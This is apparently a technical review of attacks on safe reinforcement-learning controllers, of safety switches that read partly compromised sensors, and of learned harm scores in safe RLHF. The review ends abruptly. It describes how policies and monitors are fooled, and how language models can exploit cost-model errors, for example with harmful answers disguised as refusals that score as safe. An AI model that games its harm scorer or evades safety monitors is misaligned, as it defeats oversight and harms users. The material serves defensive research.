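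The max-reward attack uses a learned estimate of each action's long-run reward. At each step, it searches the allowed range for the false observation that leads the policy to the most rewarding actions. The max-cost attack does the same with an estimate of long-run cost.

In Car-Run, the ordinary policy had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 without an attack. The max-reward attack raised the reward to 625 and the cost to 184 in 200-step episodes. The max-cost attack gave almost identical figures. The cost hardly varied between episodes, which would fit a car that broke the speed limit at nearly every step once it had accelerated.

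An older attack, which makes the policy's actions differ as much as possible from its usual ones, cut the reward to 501 but left the cost at 0.04. It slowed the car down, which kept the car safe. Random noise of the same size raised the cost to 17. Noise pushed the average cost above 5 in four of the six tasks, so an ordinary sensor error could break the limit without any attacker.

The max-reward attack raised the cost in all six tasks but the reward in only four. The reward fell from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle, drops an operator would notice. In those two tasks, the attack didn't find the most rewarding false observations, since leaving the observations unchanged would have earned more.

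Policies trained with other constrained learning methods were also vulnerable. In Car-Run, the max-cost attack raised the cost from 0 to 27 for FOCOPS and from 0.02 to 23 for CVPO.

### Training under attack

As a defence, Liu and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the policy gathers experience while under attack. The learner maximises its reward under attack while keeping its cost under attack within the limit, adjusting its multiplier as usual. Training also updates the attacker's estimates as the policy changes. The researchers increased ε gradually, because a strong attack at the start can stop the learner from exploring.

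This training requires a trusted cost signal, which the simulator provides by calculating the cost from the true state even when the policy receives a false one. If a real car calculated its cost from the same faulty speedometer, it would record no violations, and training would not teach the policy to slow down.

The table shows the results of training against the max-cost attack. The rewards are for unperturbed observations.

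| Task | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, adversarial training | Cost of ordinary policy, max-reward attack | Cost after adversarial training, max-cost attack | Cost after adversarial training, max-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 184 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 79 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 121 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 89 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
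| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 20 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 81 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

In Car-Run, adversarial training almost eliminated the cost and reduced the reward by 10%. The trained car earned a reward of 553 under the max-cost attack, compared with 506 without an attack. It had probably learned to drive slowly enough that a false reading could speed it up without taking it over the limit. Adversarial training reduced the reward much more in Car-Circle (40%) and Drone-Circle (56%), and the robots lose this reward even if nobody attacks them.

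One defence penalises the policy for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly. It works for reward but did not work for safety. In Car-Circle, policies trained this way had costs of 126 under the max-cost attack and 94 under the max-reward attack.

### Which attacks the training covers

If a policy meets the limit under the worst possible max-cost attack, it meets the limit under every other attack with the same ε, because none of them causes a higher cost. This guarantee covers random noise and slow drift as well as deliberate attacks. It doesn't cover larger errors, such as those from a sensor that an attacker fully controls.

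Once the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary sequential decision problem in which its actions are the false observations. Such a problem has an optimal solution that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so attacks that are randomised or follow a pattern over time can't do more damage than the true max-cost attack.

In practice, the attacker searches with gradients and learned estimates, and may miss the worst observation. The last two columns of the table show that it did. No attack should cause more cost than the max-cost attack, but the max-reward attack clearly did in five of the six tasks, raising the cost above 5 each time. Policies trained against the max-reward attack did better, but their highest average cost under either attack was 6.8, which was still over the limit.

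*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make constrained policies unsafe without access to their true cost function. It also showed that adversarial training protects these policies inconsistently against perturbations larger than those used in training.

### A bound larger than the largest possible cost

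Liu and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on finding the worst attack. It assumes that the policy is smooth: if an observation changes by some distance, the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities is at most L times that distance. Write δ = Lε for the largest change in action probabilities that an attack can cause, and M = 1/(1 − γ) for the discounted total of a cost of 1 at every step. For a policy that meets the limit d without perturbations, the expected discounted cost under any attack of size ε is at most

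$$d+2\delta M C_m\,(1+4\gamma\delta M)\,(p+\gamma M).$$

C_m is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering a costly state at the next step. The proof first bounds the extra cost of perturbing a single step, then extends the bound to an attack on every step.

If L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, then δ is 0.05 and M is 100. The factor in front is 10, the first bracket is 1 + 19.8 = 20.8, and the second is between 99 and 100. The permitted excess is therefore between 20,592 and 20,800. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the theorem does not restrict it. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments, the permitted excess is above 160,000 and the largest possible cost is 200.

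Part of the problem is that the proof is loose, and a simpler argument gives a better bound. Imagine running the perturbed and unperturbed policies side by side, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. At each step, they choose different actions with probability at most δ. Until they first differ, their costs are the same. Even if the perturbed policy incurs the maximum cost from then on, the expected excess is at most

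$$\frac{C_m\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)}.$$

With the same numbers, this is 84, which is below 100 but still of little use. No proof based only on these quantities can improve on it, because the excess is exactly 84 if a single wrong action traps the robot in a state that costs 1 per step forever and the attack causes that action 5% of the time. The excess would stay below 5 only if the attack changed at most about one action in 1,900. A stronger guarantee would need to use facts about the robot, such as how quickly it can recover from a mistake.

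Similar bounds for reward have the same weakness. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected a constant in an earlier bound and derived several new ones. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and a 5% shift in action probabilities, the corrected bound allows a loss of 1,000, although the largest possible loss is 200. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) provides certificates for bounded perturbations, but they also apply to reward rather than a separate safety cost. The evidence that adversarial training protects the robots in these tasks is therefore experimental.

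### Perturbations that build up over time

The attacks above can push an observation one way at one step and the opposite way at the next. Many real disturbances change more slowly. A gust of wind keeps blowing in roughly the same direction, and glare on a camera may grow as the sun moves. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) defined an attack whose perturbation is at most ε at each step and changes between steps by at most a smaller amount, usually ε/5 in their experiments.

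An attacker limited to perturbations that are correlated over time has fewer options, so its best attack can't do more damage than the best unrestricted one. But the limit also makes a good attack easier to find. A steady push to one side can also upset a walking robot's balance more than pushes that alternate sides. Liang and colleagues found that robots trained to withstand ordinary attacks could still fall over under correlated ones. Their work covered only reward, not safety constraints.

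*TCRL* extends the idea to policies with a cost limit. It limits how much the attacker can change the perturbation from one step to the next, but this allowance grows at each step in proportion to the size of the previous perturbation. If the perturbation itself stays within ε, the allowance eventually stops restricting the attacker. For example, with ε = 0.05, a starting allowance of 0.01 and a growth factor of 0.1, after about 20 steps the attacker can go from one extreme to the other in a single step. According to the paper, all its attacks share the same fixed limit on perturbation size, but under a formula in its appendix the perturbation can also grow, and could exceed the ε that earlier defences were trained for.

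The new training method estimates the worst-case cost without running an attacker. It calculates the range of actions that a perturbation could cause and learns the long-run cost of the worst action in that range. (The printed training formula takes the lowest cost in the range, which would estimate the best case instead.) Two further constraints limit how correlated the rewards are over time and how abruptly their spread changes, to make it harder for an attacker to learn from the rewards.

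The researchers tested ball and car robots with 10 seeds and 50 episodes per result, again with a cost limit of 5. The table compares their method with the max-cost adversarial training of Liu and colleagues.

| Task | Correlated attack, max-cost training | Correlated attack, new method | Max-cost attack, max-cost training | Max-cost attack, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
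| Ball-Run | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Under the correlated attack, the new method greatly reduced the cost in the ball tasks. In the car tasks, the difference was small and both methods stayed within the limit. Under the max-cost attack, the new method's cost was higher than the other method's in all four tasks and exceeded 5 in three of them.

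The correlated attack was also a weak test of the new policies. It was designed to lower the reward and raise the cost, with a weight of less than 1 on the cost. But in Car-Run, the new policy's reward rose from 760 without an attack to 900 under it, while its cost rose only from 0 to 0.18. The attacker would have scored better on this objective by leaving the observations alone, both in Car-Run and in the other three tasks. A fairer comparison uses the highest cost under any of the attacks tested. By this measure, the new method was safer than max-cost training in the two ball tasks (15.6 against 25.3, and 6.6 against 29.3) and less safe in the two car tasks (7.6 against 5.4, and 0.72 against 0.44).

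## Safety switches that read partly compromised sensors

The attackers in those experiments could shift every observation, but only slightly. An intruder who takes over a sensor can make it report any value, but may be able to compromise only a few sensors. Guarantees against this intruder assume a limit on the number of compromised sensors rather than on the size of their errors. These guarantees matter for a common safety device, a simple switch that takes control from a learned policy when the measurements indicate danger.

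Suppose a tank is safe while its pressure is at most 0.5. Two gauges read 0.2 and 0.9, and either may be false. Shutting down stops a safe process if the pressure is really 0.2, while carrying on risks an explosion if it is 0.9. A rule based only on the two readings must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

A third gauge solves the problem if the switch uses the median reading and at most one gauge is false. Suppose the other two gauges read 0.86 and 0.90. If the false gauge reads below 0.86, the median is 0.86, and if it reads above 0.90, the median is 0.90. Otherwise the median is the false reading, which does no harm because it lies between the other two. In general, the median of 2q + 1 gauges withstands q false ones, which also makes medians attractive for pooling human reports.

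However, few machines carry three copies of every sensor. Most have a mix of instruments that measure different things, and the switch has to use all their readings to determine whether the system is in danger.

### What the switch has to know

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance main controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor, a verified backup controller and a switch between the two controllers. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The main controller can be a learned policy, and the safety proof does not depend on how it was trained. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design for this reason.

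The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. A drone that flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything, but its state is no longer recoverable. The monitor should therefore switch to the backup controller before the drone is 10 metres away, say at 12 metres, and it needs the drone's position and speed to do so.

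### Recovering the state from partly false readings

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a monitor can recover the state of a system exactly although some sensors are false. Their model is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+e_t.$$

Here x is the state (such as position and speed), A describes how it changes, and C describes what each sensor measures. The entries of e are zero for uncompromised sensors and can be anything for compromised ones. The monitor is given A and C, but not which sensors are compromised. Control inputs don't change the result if the monitor is given them too.

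*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) defines a system as k-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any k sensors are removed. A monitor can recover the state despite false readings from any q sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

The number is 2q rather than q because the monitor has to rule out every other explanation of the readings. Suppose two states each fit the readings on all but q sensors. Then both fit the readings on all but at most 2q sensors. If those remaining sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same. But if the two states would produce different readings on only 2q sensors, the actual readings may match one state on half of those sensors and the other state on the other half. Either state is then possible if q sensors are false, as with the pressures of 0.2 and 0.9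 in the tank.

A vehicle on a straight track might have two position sensors and two speed sensors. The monitor can work out speed by comparing successive position readings, but it can't work out the starting position from speed readings. Removing both position sensors therefore leaves the position unknown, so the vehicle isn't 2-sparse observable and can't tolerate even one false sensor. Adding a third position sensor fixes this, but adding more speed sensors doesn't.

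The same condition defines an error-correcting code, in which redundant symbols let a receiver repair a corrupted message. It also means that a system can never tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all choices of A and C, the system can tolerate false readings from any number of sensors below half. Real machines can be exceptions because their matrices have structure that generic matrices lack. For example, the formula gives one false sensor for the vehicle with four sensors, but the vehicle can't tolerate any.

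The monitor can estimate the state by searching for the one that the fewest sensors contradict. This search is NP-hard in general. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually replace such counting problems with easier ones or use greedy searches. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the disagreements, which a computer can do quickly. For identical gauges, this gives the median reading.

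The shortcut can fail where the exact search succeeds. Suppose two gauges measure x, a third measures 10x, and they read 0.2, 0.2 and 9. The exact search picks 0.2, which matches two of the three gauges. The shortcut picks 0.9 because it minimizes total disagreement, which is 1.4 for 0.9 and 7 for 0.2. Rescaling the third gauge would fix this example. In general, the shortcut withstands q false sensors only if, between any two states, the total change in any q sensors' readings is smaller than the total change in all the others' readings.

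In a simulated power network with 35 sensors, the shortcut recovered the state in all 200 runs when up to four sensors were false, and in more than 90% when up to 12 were. The researchers chose the false sensors at random, so the runs don't show what would happen with the worst choice. They also never falsified the sensor for one generator's rotor angle, because the other 34 can't determine the state without it. Their theorem therefore implies that the network can't tolerate even one false sensor unless the rotor-angle sensor is trusted.

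The number of sensors can also be misleading if they fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of a component remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. For example, three cameras that feed the same image classifier may all miss the same obstacle, and taking the median of the three results would not correct the error.

### An action that suits every plausible state

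A controller may be able to keep a system safe without knowing its exact state. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, do this with a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from its limit. The controller may choose only actions that shrink this distance by at most a fixed share per step, so the distance can approach zero but never becomes negative. If the share is 5% and a vehicle is 10 metres from a wall, it must still be at least 9.5 metres away after the next step.

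At each step, the method lists every state consistent with the readings, assuming that at most s sensors are false. Among the actions that obey the barrier rule for every listed state, it then picks the one closest to the planned action. The true state is always on the list, so the system stays safe if all the listed states were safe at the start and a suitable action exists at every step.

Tan and colleagues used a test vehicle that moves in a plane and has eight sensors, two for each position and speed coordinate. When three sensors gave false readings, the full set of readings fitted four different states, and the controller kept the vehicle inside the permitted square without identifying the true one. The researchers also showed that if one sensor is false, the position may be ambiguous but the speed isn't, because four sensors register a change in speed along each axis. A designer can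 therefore guarantee in advance that a speed limit will hold under any such attack, but can't guarantee a position limit.

Listing the states takes time because there are 56 ways to ignore three of eight sensors and 462 ways to ignore five of eleven. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) split the motion into independent components and guard against the worst plausible value of each, even if no single state combines those values. In their example with five false sensors out of eleven, at least nine sensors register each component. At least four of those are accurate and support the true value, so any value that fewer than four support must be false. The method kept the system safe but departed further from the planned actions.

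An action that suits every plausible state may not exist. If one plausible state requires a hard left turn and another a hard right turn, every choice is dangerous in one of them. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) acknowledges the same problem for barrier functions represented by neural networks. In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), Tan, Sundar and colleagues extended the method to noisy sensors and flew a real drone with it. Their theorem assumes that a suitable action always exists, which they say is hard to verify. When the drone's controller finds none, it commands zero velocity, a sensible precaution that the theorem doesn't cover.

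### What a switch needs in order to keep the policy running

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) applied these ideas to the Simplex switch. A learned policy shifts traffic between the cells of a mobile phone network, the areas that individual antennas serve. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own, and others come from counters inside the base stations, which phones can't falsify. A monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the load leaves a trigger zone, which lies inside the set of recoverable states.

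A monitor that always hands over control is safe but useless. Al-Eryani therefore considers a monitor that may interrupt the policy only once the load has actually left the trigger zone. With noise-free measurements, this monitor keeps the network safe against any q false channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. The "only if" half assumes that the policy can push the network into states the monitor can't tell apart. A policy with too few controls sometimes can't do this, and the network is then safe even if it isn't 2q-sparse observable.

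Al-Eryani assumes that the set of compromised sensors stays the same, as do Fawzi and colleagues, who argue that seizing a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. Al-Eryani warns that an attacker who moves between channels can defeat networks that withstand a fixed set.

The monitor needs only the quantity that the safety limit concerns, not the whole state. It can tolerate q false channels if, after any 2q channels are removed, all states that the remaining channels can't distinguish agree on that quantity. Al-Eryani's example is a ring of six cells with six phone channels and two internal counters. It tolerates one false channel if the limit applies to every cell, two if it applies to one cell or to two opposite cells, and three if it applies to the total load. Limits on three cells bring no gain. A limit on total load raised the number of tolerable false channels in 78% of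 32 simulated networks, but never in networks whose cells form a one-way chain.

This gain can have a drawback. Al-Eryani measures each cell's load as a deviation from its target, and a deviation of 1 means overload. One cell at +2 and another at −2 leave the total unchanged, so a limit on total load would allow an overload that a limit on each cell would forbid. A designer's reason for choosing the narrower limit should be that it describes the harm, not that it is easier to defend.

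### Trusted channels

Designers can do more by putting some measurements out of the attacker's reach. With three internal counters and six phone channels, the ring tolerates two false channels if any channel can be false, but it tolerates all six false phone channels if the counters are secure. The three counters determine the state by themselves, so the monitor can ignore the phones. The original design's two counters don't determine the state by themselves, and securing them leaves the number of false channels it tolerates at one.

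The placement of the counters matters as much as their number. In a search on this ring, two counters were enough if they monitored neighbouring cells, although spreading them out might seem better. Other networks may need a different arrangement, so a designer has to compute it for each one.

A monitor with no trusted channel has no reliable signal to use when its other inputs are compromised. Some proposals for networks run by several learned agents score each agent by how well its messages match what its peers expect. Al-Eryani tested such a score with five agents that all honestly reported what they inferred from partly false data. The load reached 35 times the overload level, but no agent's trust score fell below 0.48 out of 1. The same score fell to 0.02 for an agent that was simply wrong. The score measured agreement, and the five agents agreed because the same false data had misled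 them all.

Encryption and digital signatures don't make a channel trusted in this sense. A signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way. If someone moves a server room's thermometer next to the cold-air outlet, it can sign every reading correctly and still report 18 degrees while the servers overheat. A hacked thermometer can also sign false readings. Signatures do help against changes in transit, and *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) examines how checking only some messages affects the error an attacker can cause.

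An attacker may also create a real danger that the sensors measure correctly. Al-Eryani simulated phones that added genuine traffic to one cell. The switch kept the network within its limits at two extra sessions per period, but not at five. The monitor detected the overload and correctly handed control to the fallback, but the fallback couldn't shed enough traffic.

### Safety or continued operation

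Without enough uncompromised or trusted channels, the same readings fit several states, some safe and some unsafe. Al-Eryani compared ways to act on such readings in one simulated attack on the ring with two counters, where the load must stay below 1.

| When the monitor hands over | Handover | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| When one chosen plausible state is dangerous (worst choice) | never | 52.9 |
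| Whenever the plausible states disagree | step 5 | 0.23 |
| When any plausible state has left the trigger zone | step 13 | 0.58 |
| Same rule, but with out-of-date states | step 18 | 18.5 |

The third rule is the best of these. The most dangerous plausible state is at least as bad as the true one, so the monitor never misses a real danger. The rule also lets the policy run while the disagreement is harmless. The last row shows that the monitor must also project its estimates forward to the present, since it infers them from past readings.

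But the attacker can still force a shutdown at will by making a dangerous state plausible. For the tank with gauges at 0.2 and 0.9, the third rule always triggers a shutdown. This is acceptable if a shutdown does little harm, but shutting down a hospital's power supply might be the harm the attacker wanted.

A timely handover is also not enough if the fallback relies on the same false readings. A brake works wherever the vehicle is, but Al-Eryani's fallback has to steer the load back to its target, and the proofs assume it can. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a controller can bring a system to its target fast enough despite q false sensors, the system's state can also be recovered from the readings. So where the readings don't determine the state, a fallback of this kind needs its own trusted sensors.

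### What noise changes

Even uncompromised sensors have small measurement errors. According to *Robust State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks* (2016), Pajic and colleagues proved that if the noise is bounded and the condition for the noise-free case holds, the worst estimation error is also bounded. That error may still be too large for a switch, so Al-Eryani worked out how much noise the monitor can tolerate.

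Let v be the largest total noise in one series of readings. Let m be the smallest response of the remaining sensors to a one-unit change in the safety quantity, after the removal of the worst 2q channels. Two states that fit the same readings can then differ in that quantity by at most 2v/m. If the policy should be free to run up to a true level of τ₀ and the monitor hands over at τ, it avoids needless handovers exactly when

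$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2v}{\tau-\tau_0}.$$

In Al-Eryani's example, m is 0.913, τ₀ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3. With v = 0.03, plausible states differ by at most 0.07, which is less than the gap of 0.1 between τ₀ and τ. With v = 0.1, they can differ by 0.22, and the monitor may interrupt a policy that was well within its limits. It still doesn't miss a real danger, because bounded noise never removes the true state from the list of plausible states.

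The usual statistical model of noise puts no upper bound on its size, so no guarantee can hold with certainty. The monitor has to discard states that fit the readings too poorly, and occasionally it will discard the true one. If the monitor makes this error once in a million checks and checks 100 times a second, the error occurs about every three hours. Not every such error leads to an accident, but the designer has to include the error rate in the safety claim. The "only if" half of the theorem is unaffected, because noise doesn't help the monitor distinguish states that produce identical readings.

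Small errors in the model can also make a system look safer than it is. Al-Eryani estimated the ring's dynamics from 400 samples, with an error of about 0.14%. With this estimate, the exact test for sparse observability gave three as the number of false channels the ring tolerates, when the correct number is one. The errors gave hidden differences between states a small effect on the modeled sensor readings, far too faint to detect in practice. Ignoring any response below 0.001 restored the correct answer, and the formula above gives the threshold to use for a known level of noise.

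## A learned harm score in language-model training

No instrument can measure the harm in a paragraph of text, so developers of language models estimate it with cost models trained on human judgments. The safety signal therefore comes from a neural network that makes errors, and the language model trains directly against that network's scores.

Most such methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with high scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a constrained problem, with one score for helpfulness and another for harm. Its language model, Alpaca-7B, is small and old by current standards, but later methods still start from the Safe RLHF design.

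### Separate judgments of help and harm

If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, detailed instructions are more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. A rater who must choose the better answer has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had raters judge the two separately. Raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

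The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Suppose raters found answer y₁ more harmful than y₂, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for this pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

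The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones, so zero is the boundary between safe and harmful. σ(C) is the model's estimate of the probability that an answer is worse than a borderline one, which is 99.3% at a cost of 5 and 0.7% at −5.

A cost model trained on all the data ranked 70% of test pairs correctly and gave 86% of answers a score with the correct sign.

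Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score of at most zero, but standard reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that. They instead limited the average score, using a multiplier that changed during training. This balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the seven fixed weights they compared it with.

The researchers ran the process three times. Each round used new answers from the latest language model, new human judgments, and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. On a set of evaluation prompts, human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The raters also found the final model more helpful. Because new human judgments corrected the cost model between rounds, the results don't show how long a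 single cost model would have stayed reliable.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that changed different parts of this design. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

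### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

A limit on the average harm score can let harmful answers through even if every score is correct. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a safe answer scored −10 and a harmful one scored 5, which average −2.5, so the model passes. One answer scored −10 can also offset two scored 4.9, so a model could pass with two-thirds of its answers harmful. In one experiment, the starting model met the average limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

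Their method replaces C with max(C, 0) in the penalty. Answers scored as safe then count as zero, so they can't offset harmful ones. They proved that with an unlimited penalty weight, this is equivalent to requiring every answer to have a cost of at most zero. In practice they capped the weight, so some answers still had costs above zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of bad cases instead. They consider a developer who wants to preserve an existing model's safety while training it on a new task. For each of 5,000 prompts with an approved safe answer, they measure how far the log-probability of that answer has dropped since training began. At most 5% of the prompts may show a drop of more than 0.1.

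A count of violations changes in jumps, which gives the training algorithm no direction to follow, so they replace it with a continuous upper bound. With their settings, the bound simplifies to

$$\text{average of }\max(\text{drop},0)\;\le\;0.005.$$

If more than 5% of the prompts had drops above 0.1, this average would exceed 0.005. Keeping the average at or below 0.005 therefore limits the share of such prompts to 5%. Improvements on some prompts can't offset drops on others in this average.

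In one test, models were trained on a sentiment task, and half the new training data was harmful. Before training, a classifier judged 35% of a small Qwen model's answers harmful. Ordinary training raised this to 55%, while the constrained method left it at 34%. With the constrained method, a Llama model went from 79% to 78%. The constraint kept each model about as safe as it was at the start, even if that was not very safe. The method doesn't use a cost model, but its signal is still a proxy for harm because it tracks only the approved answers to a fixed set of prompts.

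### How selection finds the errors

Errors in the score are a separate problem. Suppose the true costs of a model's possible answers to a risky prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cost model adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any score is then error, so an answer scored at −3 has an expected true cost of −1.5. Choosing answers with lower scores still reduces the expected true cost, but only by half as much as the score falls.

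Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 opens like a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions. Its true cost is 3, but the cost model scores it at −10. The table shows the average result if a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the lowest score.

| Answers generated | Score of the chosen answer | True cost of the chosen answer | Chance of choosing a disguised harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
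| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | −2.3 | −1.0 | 1% |
| 100 | −4.2 | −1.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | −8.0 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | −10.0 | 3.0 | over 99.9% |

Up to 100 answers, the score and the true cost both fall. Beyond 100, the score keeps falling, but the answers become more harmful than they were without any selection. Researchers call this overoptimisation. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern when they optimised against an imperfect reward model and checked the results with a stronger one.

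Reinforcement learning can have this effect without anyone generating 10,000 answers to one prompt, because it raises the probability of answers that scored well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the language model has no representation of the scorer's weakness.

Peng and colleagues' rectified cost treats −10 and −1 alike, so in this example it would give the disguised answer no advantage over other answers scored as safe. But if dangerous instructions earn a higher helpfulness score, the reward would still favour the disguised answer over the harmless ones.

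### Staying close to the original model

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, to keep the policy from drifting towards unusual outputs that the scorer misjudges. The standard measure of distance between the new model π and the original π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

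Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then achieve arbitrarily good scores while being no better than the original model and having almost no KL divergence from it. This is possible because making a very rare output slightly less rare adds little KL divergence.

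For example, suppose the cost model understates harm by more than t with probability 1/t². A policy could lower its average score by about 20, at a divergence of only 0.08, by raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 to one in 10,000 would lower the score by the same amount at a divergence of about 0.001. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, raising it to these same levels would lower the score by about 10 in each case, at a divergence of about 10, so the penalty would work.

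Such a policy behaves like the original model in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so a sample of its outputs might reveal nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same result, originally called detection impossible. A reader objected that the extreme scores would stand out during training, and the post now calls detection difficult.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. They proved that if such errors are also independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy better without limit. They expect heavy-tailed errors to be more likely when scores come from open-ended real-world tasks. The post suggests confining scores to a fixed range or capping how much more likely any action can become. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy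 against a set of scores that correlate well enough with the true reward.

Picking the best of n answers is less prone to this extreme failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the expected score grows only as a power of log n for many heavy-tailed scores, though not for power laws such as 1/t². The example with disguised answers shows that this method can still pick harmful answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) recommends more cautious selection when high scores have a long tail.

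### Whether exploitation is unavoidable

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that optimising a score that compresses a complex goal inevitably leads to exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* objects that a single number can sometimes rank outputs perfectly for a given task.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two scores as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This happens, for example, when a small change to a policy lowers its measured cost but raises its true cost. The paper proves that two scores are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. The proof assumes that the available policies include every small variation of at least one policy. Limiting the choice to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem.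 Limiting it to a finite list can avoid it, because for almost any such list there is an imperfect score that never reverses the true order.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover a typical language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are over 30 trillion possible three-piece openings, and a network with 7 billion parameters can't adjust its behaviour after each one independently. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the reversals are or whether training would find them.

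Ranking policies correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for enforcing a limit on harm. A score that reports half the true harm ranks all policies correctly but allows up to twice the permitted harm. A score that overstates harm by varying amounts may rank policies wrongly, but any policy that meets the limit under that score also meets the true limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the question of when optimising an imperfect score remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

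### Scores compared with other judges

The direct way to look for exploitation is to compare harm scores with independent judgments during training. Dai and colleagues tracked the harm score throughout a training run, but had people judge only the model at the end of each round.

Peng and colleagues used a cost model, and GPT-4 as a second judge, to measure the share of safe answers before and after training. The table includes SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

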